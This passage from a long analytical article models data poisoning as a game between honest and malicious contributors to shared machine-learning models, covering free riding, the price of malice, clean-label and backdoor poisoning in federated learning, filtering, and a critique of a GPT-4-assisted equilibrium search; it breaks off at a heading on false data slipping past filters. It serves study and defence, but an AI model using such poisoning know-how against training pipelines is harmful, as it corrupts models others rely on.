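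Their proof does not cover the sample-size model, because the attacker's payoff there is linear in m rather than single-peaked. Still, 200 genuine and 300 false items remain an equilibrium if checking the size of the honest contribution takes effort or money, since an attacker who already expects 200 learns nothing by checking. An honest contributor who wants to deter an attack should therefore make that size visible without either. Secure aggregation in federated learning does the opposite by hiding individual updates.

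Morgan and Várdy also find an exception in tournaments, where the second player sees a result that depends on both the first player's effort and luck. Looking is then informative even if the effort was predictable, and the first player keeps the advantage of committing as long as the cost of looking is low enough. By analogy, a curator might help deter the malicious contributor by publishing the accuracy of an early model trained on the honest data, although nobody has analysed that version of the data game.

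### A contest in which dearer attacks mean more attacks

In both solved models, a higher fabrication cost never increases the amount of false data. Naroditskiy, Jennings and colleagues (2014), in *Crowdsourcing contest dilemma*, reach a less reassuring conclusion about a different game. They had in mind the DARPA Shredder Challenge, a competition to reassemble shredded documents, in which attackers repeatedly destroyed the progress of a team that had invited the public to help.

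The model has two firms competing for a prize. Each can solve a task in-house or open it to the crowd, which is usually more productive but exposes the firm to sabotage. The firms then see each other's progress and decide whether to attack. An attack costs a fraction q of the prize and sets the rival back by a fixed amount. The interesting case occurs when both firms use the crowd and the weaker one is close enough to overtake the stronger by attacking.

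The weaker firm wants to attack if the stronger one does not, but the stronger firm wants to attack only if the weaker one does, because setting the rival back protects its lead. There is no equilibrium without randomising. In the mixed equilibrium, the weaker firm attacks with probability q and the stronger one with probability 1 − q. A higher cost therefore makes the weaker firm attack more often. The expected number of attacks is always one, and the weaker firm wins with probability q². Raising q from 0.2 to 0.6 increases that probability from 4% to 36%.

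Each firm's probability has to keep the other firm indifferent. When attacks are expensive, the stronger firm is reluctant to pay for a defensive attack, so the weaker firm is more likely to get away with an attack.

If attacks succeed with probability s, they stop only when the cost of attacking, q, exceeds s. With s = 0.8, raising q from 0.3 to 0.5 increases the weaker firm's probability of attacking from 47% to 78%. At q = 0.7, the weaker firm always attacks and the stronger one never does. Both stop attacking only when q exceeds 0.8.

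The table game behaves similarly. If the malicious contributor's cost of supplying much data rises from 15 points to 20, it still attacks with probability 1/3, because that keeps the honest contributor indifferent. But the honest contributor now supplies much data with probability 1/3 instead of 2/3, and average accuracy falls from 83.3 to 80. Once the cost exceeds 25 points, an attack is never worthwhile and accuracy is 85. Raising the cost of attacking therefore improves accuracy only if the increase is large enough.

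The sample-size model avoids this problem because the honest contributor has diminishing returns. As c_m rises, the honest contributor cuts back, each remaining genuine item becomes more valuable, and it takes fewer false items to keep them supplying that amount. In the table game they can only choose between two amounts, so they can't adjust gradually. The perverse effect is therefore mainly a concern in settings with all-or-nothing decisions, such as whether a hospital joins a federated project.

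Naroditskiy and colleagues conclude that limiting the damage from an attack is better than making attacks more expensive. When an attack can cut productivity by less than half of the maximum, using the crowd is the only equilibrium, regardless of what attacks cost. When it can cut productivity by three-quarters, both firms work in-house unless an attack costs at least 89% of the prize. They warn that these conclusions depend on a simple model with two firms that can see each other's progress, and they leave experiments to future work.

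Repeated play does not reliably solve the problem. *Iterated crowdsourcing dilemma game* (Oishi, Cebrian and colleagues, 2014) examined 4,096 strategies that react to the opponent's last action and found that repetition could make the players better off when both the damage and the cost of an attack were small.

Higher costs clearly help limit duplicate accounts. *One Node, Two Roles* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) studies a blockchain that pays people to check its computations independently. An operator pays once to run the computation and then a smaller amount for each identity that claims a reward. If extra identities are cheap, existing operators register more of them and crowd out newcomers. In one real network, an extra identity cost $0.91 an hour. At that cost, most reward schemes could support at most two independent operators with one identity each. Requiring more work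 for each identity raised the maximum to 29.

### Rivals who need some accuracy

A purely malicious contributor wants accuracy to be as low as possible, but a rival with low production costs may depend on honest contributors. *Human vs. Generative AI in Content Creation Competition* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2024) models people who compete for attention with an AI system that produces content at almost no cost. The system learns from human work, so its output falls when people create less. Under mild conditions the game has a unique pure-strategy equilibrium, and human and AI content can coexist. The share model lacks this restraint because an attacker who attaches random labels to items doesn't need honest data to learn from.

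Rehsmann, Roussillon and Schweinzer (2025), in *Contesting fake news*, study rivals who share an interest in some accuracy. Two firms sell products that buyers cannot tell apart, except through a public label that ranks one above the other. Each firm can pay to make the label more precise or less precise, and the precision is the sum of their contributions. The better firm corresponds roughly to an honest contributor. The worse firm is more complicated, because two effects pull it in opposite directions:

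- A precise label lets the firms charge different prices. Without one, buyers treat the products as identical and competition drives the price down to cost, so both firms lose.
- A precise label also makes it more likely that buyers learn which product is worse.

When buyers have similar tastes, the first effect is stronger and both firms add useful information. When tastes differ enough, the worse firm switches to contributing what the paper calls fake news. In a numerical example where one product has three times the quality of the other, the better firm contributes 1.083 units of information and the worse firm −0.042. The label is still nearly as precise as it would be with the better firm alone.

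The total is positive in every equilibrium of this model. Even if misinformation costs the worse firm nothing, the firm stops before the label becomes useless, because it would lose its own profits too. In the data game, by contrast, the clean share goes to zero as c_m does in both solved models. When fabrication costs almost nothing, the outcome therefore depends on whether the attacker also needs the model to work, as a rival using the same shared model would.

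## Several contributors on each side, and contributors of unknown type

The two-player game leaves out free-riding, which arises even without attackers. When many people share a model, each benefits from everyone's data but does only the work of collecting their own, so each would prefer that the others collect it. Attackers can also free-ride, because they all benefit from the damage that any one of them does the work of causing.

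### Free riding among honest contributors

A public good is something that people can use without paying for it and without leaving less for others. A shared model is a public good for its contributors if they all receive the same model, however much data each has supplied. Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan (2022), in *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning*, analyse this case. Suppose contributor i supplies h_i genuine items at a cost of c_i each, and all the contributors together supply H. Contributor i's payoff is then:

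- a(H) − c_i·h_i

The equilibrium takes three steps:

1. One more item raises accuracy by the slope of the learning curve at H, whoever supplies it.
2. Each contributor keeps adding items until this slope falls to their own cost.
3. The slope falls as H grows, so the contributor with the lowest cost is the last to stop. By then the slope is below everyone else's cost, and the others supply nothing.

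The total is therefore what the contributor with the lowest costs would have collected alone. Karimireddy and colleagues give the example of a law that makes self-driving car companies share their data. The companies would collect less in response, and the shared pool would be no larger than what the company with the lowest costs had before.

For example, if the loss is 1/H, as in the sample-size model, with no attackers and a cost of 0.0001 per item, ten contributors supply 100 items in total, the same as one contributor alone. If they acted as a group, they would minimise 10/H + 0.0001·H and supply 316 items.

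"Cheapest" here means the lowest cost relative to the value placed on accuracy. *SoK*, a survey of game theory for cryptocurrency security (Azouvi and Hicks, 2019), describes the same result in Hal Varian's model of system reliability. When reliability depends on everyone's total effort, the other players all free ride on the one with the highest ratio of benefit to cost. A hospital with expensive data may therefore be the only supplier if it values accuracy enough.

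Free riding can also stop a project from starting. Suppose a model is worthless below some minimum accuracy, and no contributor can supply enough data alone to reach it. Karimireddy and colleagues conclude that nobody will then supply any data, even if the group could easily supply enough together.

That conclusion depends on the contributors having different costs. Suppose accuracy is 0.95 − 6/√H, or zero if that is negative, and an item costs 0.004. A lone contributor who collects anything does best with about 83 items but still loses 0.04, and so prefers to collect none. Two contributors with this cost could supply 41 items each and gain 0.12 apiece, and neither would want to cut back. But if one of them had a slightly lower cost, that one would want slightly more data in total, and the other would leave them to collect it. The two would keep adjusting until both supplied nothing.

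In federated learning, contributors can also free ride by leaving early. Han, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Defections in Federated Learning*, simulated clients that quit for good once the shared model worked well enough on their own data. In one run, which trained an image classifier on clients with very different data, average accuracy peaked at about 46% before anyone left and fell to about 22% after 500 rounds. The clients followed a programmed rule, so the experiment measures the damage from leaving, not how often real participants would leave.

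### When contributors need different data

Karimireddy and colleagues assume that every item is equally useful to everyone, and call this a significant limitation. *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents* tests the assumption on handwritten characters from two writers. A model trained on a fixed total number of images did better on one writer's characters as that writer's share of the training set rose.

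In the paper's own model, a contributor gets 1 if the shared model reaches a target accuracy on their data and 0 otherwise, minus the cost of the items they supply. The example without a pure equilibrium has three contributors, A, B and C. Each cares mostly about one kind of input, and the targets are low enough that one item from the right person is enough to meet them. A's target can be met by an item from A or B, B's by an item from B or C, and C's by an item from C or A.

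A therefore supplies an item only if B does not, B only if C does not, and C only if A does not. If A supplies an item, C does not need to, so B must, which makes A's item unnecessary. If A does not supply an item, C must, so B does not, and A then needs to supply one.

The players can still randomise. If an item costs c, there is an equilibrium in which each player supplies one with probability 1 − c. Each then expects a payoff of 1 − c, the same as working alone. Two items would have been enough for all three contributors, but free riding eliminates the entire potential gain from collaborating.

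Even a pure equilibrium can be wasteful. In another of the paper's examples, Alice and Bob both need a model that handles two kinds of input, but each rarely sees the kind that the other usually sees. If 2% of Alice's items are of Bob's kind, one item from each of them is usually enough. But if Bob supplies nothing, Alice needs about 50 items on average to find one of his kind. This is also an equilibrium, since Bob already gets the model he needs and Alice cannot reach her target with less data.

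Alice and Bob could at least settle on the better equilibrium, but the paper also constructs cases in which every equilibrium is wasteful. In these cases, one contributor's data would save the other a great deal of work, but that contributor has already met its own target. The ratio of the data supplied in the best equilibrium to the data needed under full cooperation then grows without limit as the target error ε shrinks. It grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, so tightening the target from 1% to 0.01% roughly doubles the ratio.

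Differences between contributors also have an advantage, which is that they make free riding harder. *Understanding Federated Learning Through the Lens of Mechanism Design* gives each pair of contributors a relevance weight w, so that an item from one hospital is worth w of the other's own items. The paper is mainly about payment schemes, but its accuracy function also determines what happens without payments. Suppose two hospitals would collect T₁ and T₂ items on their own. Each tops up the data useful to it until it reaches that amount:

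- h₁ + w·h₂ = T₁
- h₂ + w·h₁ = T₂

If T₁ and T₂ are both 100 and w is 0.5, each hospital supplies about 67 items, or 133 in total. With w = 1 the total would be 100, as in Karimireddy and colleagues' model, and with w = 0 it would be 200. If T₁ is greater than T₂, the second hospital supplies data only if T₂ is greater than w·T₁. The result that only the lowest-cost contributor is active therefore holds only if the contributors' data are close substitutes.

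The weights can also be negative. Examples in the paper include hospitals with different clinical protocols, whose data may bias each other's models, and contributors who add noise to protect privacy. With w = −0.2, each of two hospitals would supply 125 items to get the accuracy that 100 would give it alone. Honest contributors can harm each other much as attackers would, and both hospitals would do better to train separately.

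### Free riding among attackers

Adding attackers to the share model hardly complicates it if all genuine items are equally effective and so are all false ones. The effect of one more item then depends only on the totals, not on who supplies it. On each side, the contributor with the lowest cost supplies items until this effect equals their cost. Those with higher costs would lose by adding items, so they supply nothing. The equilibrium is therefore that of the two-player game between the two lowest-cost contributors, with a clean share of c_m/(c_h+c_m), where c_h and c_m are now the lowest costs on the honest and malicious sides.

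If several contributors tie for the lowest cost, the total stays the same and they can divide it in any way. Doubling the number of attackers doesn't change the total unless a new attacker has a lower cost than the existing ones. Sample-size equilibria have the same property, because there too an item's effect doesn't depend on who supplied it.

This also makes it hard to stop an attack by banning the attacker. Suppose the lowest-cost honest contributor and the lowest-cost attacker both have costs of 0.0005, and the next attacker has a cost of 0.0006. If the curator bans the first attacker, the second takes over, and the clean share rises only from 50% to 55%. The second attacker supplied nothing before the ban and looked harmless.

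Free riding requires the attackers to want the same damage. Two people who plant backdoors with different triggers cannot rely on each other's poison, so each has to supply their own. The result also assumes that the lowest-cost contributor never runs out of items. If that contributor does run out, the one with the next-lowest cost makes up some of the shortfall.

A group that shares its costs can avoid free riding. Ten honest contributors who act together gain ten times as much from each point of accuracy as one contributor would alone, which is equivalent to dividing c_h by ten. The table shows what happens when ten people on each side, all with a cost of 0.0005, act separately or together. The payoffs are averages per person.

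| Honest side | Malicious side | Genuine items | False items | Clean share | Honest payoff | Malicious payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| separate | separate | 500 | 500 | 50% | 0.48 | −0.53 |
| together | separate | 1,653 | 165 | 91% | 0.83 | −0.92 |
| separate | together | 165 | 1,653 | 9% | 0.08 | −0.17 |
| together | together | 5,000 | 5,000 | 50% | 0.25 | −0.75 |

The two groups are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by organising, whatever the other side does. But if both organise, the clean share is the same as if neither had, and everyone is worse off because they spend ten times as much on data.

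In practice, the malicious side may find it easier to organise. One person with a thousand fake accounts is still a single player, and the Pravda network's many websites probably are too. People who write genuine web pages are not organised in this way. But a consortium of hospitals can share costs by contract, and in the sample-size model a small consortium may be enough to stop an attack. With c_h = 0.0001 and c_m = 0.000025, separate honest contributors supply 200 items and face 300 false ones. Four who share their costs also supply 200 items but face no attack, because they would supply that many even without an attacker, while separate contributors would cut back.

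### When nobody knows who is malicious

Suppose an attacker is present with probability p, and the honest contributor knows p but not whether the attacker is present. In the sample-size model, the expected loss is 1/h + p·m/h².

1. As in the two-player game, an attacker who is present settles for a limited amount only if h = 1/√c_m.
2. The honest contributor's best response depends on the expected number of false items, p·m. This must therefore equal the number that a certain attacker would supply.
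3. An attacker who is present with probability p thus supplies 1/p times as much. Honest supply and the expected loss do not change.

Making attackers rarer makes each attack larger but doesn't change average accuracy. With the same costs as before, an attacker who is always present supplies 300 false items, while one who is present one time in ten supplies 3,000. In the second case, the loss is 0.08 when the attacker is present and 0.005 when they are absent, which averages 0.0125, the same as when the attacker is always present. The honest contributor supplies 200 items in both cases.

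This works only while the attacker can produce enough false data. If the attacker can make at most 1,000 items, the limit takes effect once p falls below 0.3. At p = 0.1, the honest contributor cuts back to about 152 items and the expected loss falls to 0.011. As p approaches zero, the honest contributor's supply returns to 100 items.

The same reasoning covers several possible attackers, because only the expected total of false items matters. If each of 20 strangers is malicious with probability 0.1, there are two attackers on average, and 150 false items from each are enough to keep honest supply at 200.

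In the share model, uncertainty reduces honest supply instead. Genuine items there are useful only for diluting false ones, so if an attacker is present with probability p, the honest contributor behaves as if their cost were c_h/p. With both costs at 0.0005 and p = 0.1, the honest contributor supplies 17 items instead of 500, and only 9% of the data is clean when an attack comes. A real contributor would need more than 17 items to train a model even without an attacker, so the sample-size model is the better guide here.

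### The price of malice

In *When Selfish Meets Evil*, Moscibroda, Schmid and Wattenhofer (2006) asked how much malicious players harm a system whose other players are selfish. They introduced the price of malice, which is the ratio of the selfish players' total cost in the worst equilibrium with malicious players to their total cost in the worst equilibrium without them. A price above 1 means malicious players do harm. In the sample-size example, when an attacker is certain to be present, a single honest contributor's loss plus collection cost rises from 0.02 to 0.0325, so the price of malice is about 1.6.

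Their own example is a computer network whose users decide whether to install antivirus software. A virus starts at a random computer and spreads through all the unprotected ones connected to it. As Azouvi and Hicks explain, the result depends on whether the selfish users know that some users are malicious. If they know, they may protect themselves out of fear, and everyone may end up safer than in a network of only selfish users. The journal version, *The Price of Malice*, finds such an improvement when selfish users are highly risk-averse.

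Whether an honest contributor knows about the attacker matters at least as much in data supply. An honest contributor who did not know would supply 100 items, and each false item would then do four times as much damage as it cost to make. An attacker with a limit of 1,000 items would supply them all, and the loss would be 0.11 instead of 0.0125.

Honest contributors also supply more data when they fear an attack, but the attack still does net harm. False labels make each additional genuine item slightly less effective, so contributors stop collecting at a smaller effective sample than they would have reached without the attack. They replace most of what a small attack destroys, but never all of it, whatever the learning curve.

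Expecting an attack that never comes can partly offset free riding. Suppose ten honest contributors use the model and one of them pays for all the data. Without any threat, they supply 100 items, and their losses and costs total 0.11. If they wrongly expect 300 false items, they supply 200 and the total falls to 0.07, close to the 0.063 that full cooperation would achieve. With a real attacker, it would be 0.145. Contributors who noticed that no attacks ever came would presumably stop expecting them.

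### Malicious drivers

Much of the theory of malicious players concerns congestion games, in which players choose roads or network links that slow down as more people use them. In Gairing (2008), *Malicious Bayesian Congestion Games*, each player is malicious with some probability and otherwise tries to keep their own delay short. A pure equilibrium may not exist, and there is no known efficient method for determining in general whether a game has one. When delays rise linearly with traffic and all players are equally likely to be malicious, the price of malice grows in proportion to the expected number of malicious players.

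Data supply differs from Gairing's model, at least if false items cost money. Malicious players in that model pay nothing to do harm and each can add only a limited amount of traffic, so they have no reason to free ride and their damage adds up. The closest equivalent would be a platform where false data are free but each account can upload only a few items, and there the number of attackers would matter a great deal.

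Chakrabarty and colleagues prove a milder bound for traffic on parallel roads with linear delays. A malicious player who controls 20% of the traffic can raise the other drivers' average delay to at most 10% above the best possible average without malice. This bound doesn't extend to data, because a malicious driver takes up no more room than any other driver, while one flipped label can cancel three genuine items.

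Gairing also found that a small chance of malice can reduce delays by a factor of up to 5/2, an effect known as the windfall of malice. In Gairing's example, three players each choose between a short route with two links and a long one with three. The average delay is 2 if everyone takes the short route and 5 if everyone takes the long one, but in neither case does anyone gain by switching alone. Malicious players put traffic on every link, which slows the long route more than the short one. Even a tiny chance of malice therefore gives players on the long route a reason to switch, and the only remaining equilibrium is for everyone to take the short route.

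The bad equilibrium was easy to dislodge because the players were indifferent between the two routes. Alice and Bob's wasteful equilibrium is harder to dislodge. If there were a small chance that Alice was malicious, Bob could protect himself only by collecting about 50 items of his own, and the cost of collecting them would exceed his expected loss from the risk. Nobody has shown a windfall of this kind in data supply.

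### The Joker effect

Arenas, Camacho and colleagues (2011), in *The Joker effect*, describe another way in which destructive people can promote cooperation. Their model divides a population into three types. Cooperators pay 1 to produce a benefit of r, free riders share the benefit without paying, and "jokers" take no share but do damage d. In a group of n people with x cooperators and j jokers, the payoffs are:

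- free rider: (r·x − d·j)/(n − j)
- cooperator: the same, minus 1
- joker: 0

People occasionally change type at random, and the types with higher payoffs spread. Without jokers, free riders always do better than cooperators and take over if r is less than n. With jokers, the population goes round in a cycle:

1. Free riders displace cooperators, and the benefit disappears.
2. The free riders now share only damage, so their payoff is negative. Jokers get 0 and displace them.
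3. A single cooperator among n − 1 jokers receives r − d·(n − 1) − 1. If this is positive, cooperators displace the jokers, and the cycle starts again.

The cycle therefore requires r to be greater than 1 + d·(n − 1). With n = 5 and r = 3, d has to be below 0.5. At d = 0.4, a lone cooperator gets 0.4 and can spread. If d is above 0.5, jokers eventually take over permanently. The cycle also requires d to be above zero, because cooperation dies out when jokers do no damage.

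The cooperative periods can be short. In *Stability and robustness analysis of cooperation cycles driven by destructive agents*, Requejo, Camacho and colleagues (2012) found the cycle in simulated populations of 100 and 1,000 under three rules for how people imitate each other. When random changes of type were very rare and people always copied anyone who did better, the population spent about a third of its time in each state. When random changes were frequent, free riders usually dominated.

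Few of these assumptions fit data supply. Jokers don't want to do harm and incur no cost in doing it. People become jokers only because the damage doesn't affect them, whereas malicious contributors in the data game want the damage and incur a cost of c_m per item to cause it. The cycle also requires people to move freely between all three roles. A hospital that gives up on a shared model is unlikely to start poisoning it, though people who take part in a data strike might.

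Another obstacle is that free riders in the game cannot leave. Jokers displace them only because the shared good has become harmful, which leaves free riders with less than a joker's payoff of 0. Someone who free rides on a poisoned model can stop using it and also get 0, so they have no reason to become a joker.

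## The vehicle-image experiment of 2024

The solved models assume an accuracy function, whereas Yang and colleagues trained a real classifier on mixtures of genuine and false images. Theirs is an early published game in which honest and malicious users choose how many images to supply, and it appears as a demonstration in an *IEEE Network* article on how generative AI can help with game theory. They asked how many real images a data collector needs to get the best performance at the lowest cost, and reported that their search reached a Nash equilibrium. The trials they describe do not establish this, and one of their findings counts against it.

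### The players and the classifier

One honest user supplies photographs from a public vehicle dataset hosted by Caltech. Two malicious users supply synthetic images, each from a different kind of generator:

- A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks that train against each other. One produces images and the other tries to tell them from genuine ones, so the first learns to make convincing fakes.
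- A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. It can then start from pure noise and turn it into a new image step by step.

The classifier is a support vector machine that identifies whether an image contains a vehicle. It represents each image as a point in a high-dimensional space and finds the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two classes. Only the points nearest the boundary determine where it lies, so some false images may do a lot of harm and others none.

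The training set holds 300 images. The honest user's cost per image, in percentage points of accuracy, is 0.05 for a photograph, 0.07 for a GAN image and 0.08 for a diffusion image.

This is probably a mild form of poisoning, since a realistic synthetic vehicle with the right label might even help the classifier. The article does not report which labels the fakes carried, and its source for the claim that synthetic data do harm is a study of health data synthesised to protect privacy. An attacker who attached wrong labels could probably do more damage at the same cost.

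### The search for an equilibrium

Yang and colleagues first tried three splits of the 300 images. They then gave the results to GPT-4, which proposed the next split, and repeated this until the payoffs stopped changing. The table shows the five splits they report and each user's loss, in percentage points of accuracy.

| Trial | Genuine | GAN | Diffusion | Honest user's cost | GAN user's cost | Diffusion user's cost |
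|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 75 | 75 | 7.50 | 5.25 | 6.00 |
| 2 | 180 | 60 | 60 | 9.00 | 4.20 | 4.80 |
| 3 | 120 | 90 | 90 | 6.00 | 6.30 | 7.20 |
| 4 (GPT-4) | 135 | 83 | 82 | 6.75 | 5.81 | 6.56 |
| 5 (GPT-4) | 142 | 79 | 79 | 7.10 | 5.53 | 6.32 |

The results are in charts, and the article's text includes neither the final split nor any accuracy figures. According to the text, accuracy fell as the number of synthetic images rose. If the total stayed at 300 in that test too, each added synthetic image replaced a photograph, so some of the fall may be due to having fewer photographs.

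Yang and colleagues also compared the final split with the even split from trial 1, where half the images are genuine. They did this in two new scenarios, which used fresh batches of synthetic images from a GAN and a diffusion model. All three users got higher payoffs from the final split. The comparison tests whether the result depends on one particular batch, but not whether it would hold for other classifiers or costs.

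### Why steady payoffs are not enough

A test for a Nash equilibrium must show whether any user could gain by changing only their own amount. None of the reported trials shows this, because every split adds up to 300 and all three users' amounts change from each trial to the next. If accuracy was lower in trial 3 than in trial 1, for example, the cause could be the 30 missing photographs or the 30 extra fakes. Finding each user's best response requires separating these effects, because the honest user supplies only photographs and the attackers supply only fakes.

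If the fixed total of 300 images is a rule of the game, no user can change their amount alone, because somebody else would have to make up the difference. Every split would then be an equilibrium, but only because nobody has an alternative. If the total is not a rule, the users might want to supply far more than 300 images. At the honest user's and the GAN user's costs, for example, the share model predicts 833.

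Apart from rounding, GPT-4's proposal for trial 4 is halfway between trials 1 and 3, and its proposal for trial 5 is halfway between trials 1 and 4. A search that keeps halving the distance makes smaller and smaller changes, so the payoffs become steady whatever point it approaches, even one where a user could gain a lot by unilaterally changing their amount.

Repeatedly halving a range can find an equilibrium if there is a way to tell which half contains it. *Cooperate to Compete* (2026) studies organisations that choose how much data to generate for a shared model. It proves that the equilibrium conditions in its game reduce to a single equation for the shared model's loss, which has only one solution. Evaluating the equation at any trial value shows whether the solution is higher or lower, so repeated halving approaches it. Yang and colleagues give no such equation. A more capable language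 model than GPT-4 would not have solved this problem, because the five trials lack the information needed to work out anyone's best response.

### What the comparison with an even split implies

Beating the even split is not evidence of an equilibrium. In the table game, both contributors preferred a truce that was not an equilibrium. Here the comparison actually points the other way. Suppose the search ended at the split in trial 5, and that this was an equilibrium:

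1. The GAN user supplies four more images than in the even split, at a cost of 0.28 points. Dropping them must not pay, so they must lower accuracy by at least 0.28 points.
2. The diffusion user also supplies four more, at a cost of 0.32 points, so these must lower accuracy by at least 0.32 points.
3. If each extra fake does no more harm than the one before, removing all eight raises accuracy by at least 0.60 points.
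4. The even split also has eight more photographs, which cost the honest user 0.40 points and presumably do not lower accuracy. The honest user would therefore be at least 0.20 points better off with the even split.

But Yang and colleagues report that the honest user did better with the final split. Under these assumptions, a split that was better than the even one for all three users was not an equilibrium. The same conflict arises for any final split of 300 images in which both attackers supply more fakes, because a fake costs more than a photograph. A final split with more photographs than the even one could not have made all three users better off, because the rise in accuracy needed to compensate the honest user would hurt the attackers more than making fewer fakes would save them.

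The argument could fail if false images do little harm up to a certain number and much more beyond it. The reported differences may also be noise. For all three users to prefer trial 5's split to the even one, accuracy must fall by between 0.32 and 0.40 points. With 250 test images or fewer, each additional error lowers accuracy by at least 0.40 points, so a single test of each split could not produce a fall in that range. Yang and colleagues do not report the size of the test set or whether they trained the classifier more than once on each split.

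Noise matters even more for single images, each of which lowers accuracy by 0.05 to 0.08 points. If a classifier labels 90% of 1,000 test images correctly, the random choice of test images alone gives its measured accuracy a standard error of about 0.95 points. Testing every split on the same images reduces the error in comparisons but does not remove it, and randomly selecting different training photographs adds more.

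### Would both attackers take part?

If GAN and diffusion images are equally harmful, the GAN user has lower costs and should supply all the fakes, while the diffusion user free rides. Both supply images in equilibrium only if one more diffusion image does about 14% more harm than one more GAN image, which offsets its higher cost.

That is possible, because the two generators may make different mistakes. But the attackers supply the same number of images, to within one, in every reported trial, so the search never tested whether the diffusion user would rather stop.

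### An experiment that would settle the question

A direct test would measure accuracy for many combinations of amounts and read the best responses from the results. This approach is called empirical game-theoretic analysis. *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* (2019) describes the usual method as estimating the payoffs from repeated noisy simulations and then calculating an approximate equilibrium. With one honest user and one attacker, the vehicle experiment could go as follows:

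1. Let each user supply 0, 30, 60 and so on up to 300 images, with no fixed total. This gives 121 pairs (h, m), one of which is an empty training set.
2. For each of the other pairs, draw photographs and fakes at random, train the classifier and test it on a large fixed set of genuine images. Repeat this 30 times with new draws and average the accuracies.
3. Subtract the costs to get both users' payoffs.
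4. For each m, mark the h that gives the honest user the highest payoff. For each h, mark the m that gives the attacker the highest payoff.
5. Any pair with both marks is an equilibrium among these amounts. If there is none, calculate a mixed equilibrium from the same table.

This takes 3,600 training runs, or about 40,000 with a second attacker. That is feasible because a support vector machine trains very quickly on a few hundred images.

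Steps of 30 images make the noise manageable, since 30 photographs cost 1.5 points and 30 GAN images cost 2.1. If accuracy varies by about one point from run to run, 30 runs per pair give a standard error of about 0.26 points for the difference between two pairs. Reducing that error to 0.025 points, half the cost of one photograph, would take about 3,200 runs per pair.

The estimated payoffs would still contain some error, and many methods treat them as exact, according to the survey *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024). A better report would include the most that any player could still gain by changing only their own strategy, which *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (2026) calls exploitability. That paper bounds exploitability by the errors in the estimated payoffs, and the bound does not require a zero-sum game. For example, if every estimate is within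 0.3 points of the true payoff, no player can gain more than 0.6 points by deviating from an exact equilibrium of the estimated table.

A much smaller experiment could refute the claim for a particular split. For (142, 79, 79), it would take six new combinations, changing each user's amount in turn by 30 in each direction while keeping the other two fixed. The split is an equilibrium only if thirty more photographs raise accuracy by no more than 1.5 points and thirty fewer lower it by at least 1.5. The corresponding threshold is 2.1 points for the GAN user and 2.4 for the diffusion user.

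### Later experiments

No later study appears to have measured accuracy over a grid of amounts of genuine and false data and then calculated how much each side would supply, though several have done part of this.

*Dirty and Clean-Label attack detection using GAN discriminators* (2025) varied how many poisoned images the attacker supplied and how strongly they were altered, averaging three training runs for each combination. Overall accuracy fell with more poisoned images and with stronger alterations. But the experiment did not vary the amount of honest data or give either side a payoff.

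*Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) examines how the sizes of two groups with different aims, acting on the same system, affect each group's success. The experiment sets these sizes, so the groups do not choose them by weighing costs.

Reading equilibria from a table of results has worked in a related problem. In *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025), malicious sensors choose how often to send false reports to a centre that combines them. In a table with six malicious sensors, their best choice is to send false reports half the time, whatever the centre does, while in a table with nine it is to send them all the time. Some of the tables have no pure equilibrium, which could also happen with the vehicle images.

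The closest later work is *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues, 2026). Vehicles jointly train a classifier to recognise falsified safety messages. The attacker alters 10% of the legitimate messages on compromised vehicles to resemble falsified ones but keeps their "legitimate" labels. The classifier then tends to accept falsified messages with the same pattern.

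Sagduyu and colleagues measured how often the attack succeeded, with and without a defence, as the number of compromised vehicles rose. Given these success rates, the attacker's best response is to attack if the rate exceeds the cost of attacking, and the defender's best response to an attack is to defend if the defence lowers the rate by more than its cost. If attacking is worthwhile only when there is no defence, and defending is worthwhile against an attack, the equilibrium is mixed. In such an equilibrium, if the defence costs 0.1 and cuts the success rate from 0.8 to 0.3, the attacker attacks with probability 0.1/0.5, or 20%.

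Each of these games fixes the number of compromised vehicles in advance, so the attacker chooses only whether to attack. The honest vehicles do not choose how much data to supply. Accuracy on unaltered messages hardly changed under attack, so the two sides compete over one kind of error rather than overall accuracy.

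## When a curator can filter the data

In the solved models, the curator trains on everything contributors submit. A real curator can inspect the data and discard whatever looks false, but inspection costs money and practical filters also discard some genuine items. The curator therefore has to decide how strictly to filter, and a malicious contributor who can predict that decision will adapt to it.

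### How a filter changes each side's costs

Suppose a filter removes a fraction q of the false items and a fraction f of the genuine ones. Because rejected items cost money too, the cost per accepted item is:

- c_h/(1 − f) for the honest contributor
- c_m/(1 − q) for the malicious contributor

If q and f are constant, we can substitute these costs for c_h and c_m in the solved models to get the accepted amounts. The filter multiplies the ratio c_m/c_h by (1 − f)/(1 − q), which favours the honest side whenever q is larger than f.

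*Targeted Attacks and Defenses for Distributed Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (Demir, Erpek and colleagues, 2025) tests a filter on vehicle safety messages after an attacker has relabelled malicious messages as benign. The filter sorts the messages into two clusters and flags any message labelled benign that lies closer to the centre of the malicious cluster. It caught 78% of the relabelled messages and wrongly flagged 27% of the genuine ones. This version of the filter used the labels from before the attack, which few curators would have.

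At these rates, an accepted false item costs about 4.5 times as much as without filtering, and an accepted genuine item about 1.4 times as much. The table applies these increases to one example from each solved model. The share-model example uses c_h = 0.0005 and c_m = 0.0001, and the sample-size example uses c_h = 0.0001 and c_m = 0.000025.

| Model | Filter | Genuine submitted | False submitted | Genuine accepted | False accepted | Clean share of accepted data |
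|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | no | 278 | 1,389 | 278 | 1,389 | 17% |
| Share | yes | 480 | 2,398 | 350 | 528 | 40% |
| Sample-size | no | 200 | 300 | 200 | 300 | 40% |
| Sample-size | yes | 129 | 44 | 94 | 10 | 91% |

In the share model, the malicious contributor submits more false data once the filter is in place, because the filter makes the contest more even. A curator who counted submissions would think the attack was getting worse, even though far fewer false items enter the training set.

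In the sample-size model, filtering almost eliminates the attack but only lowers the loss from 0.0125 to about 0.0118. The honest contributor takes most of the benefit by collecting less data, which reduces their loss plus collection cost from 0.0325 to 0.0246. Without an attacker, the same filter would raise the loss by 17% because it would remove only genuine data.

All of this assumes that q stays at 78% whatever the attacker does, but an attacker who knows how the filter works can design false items that pass it.

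### Why false data gather just inside a known filter

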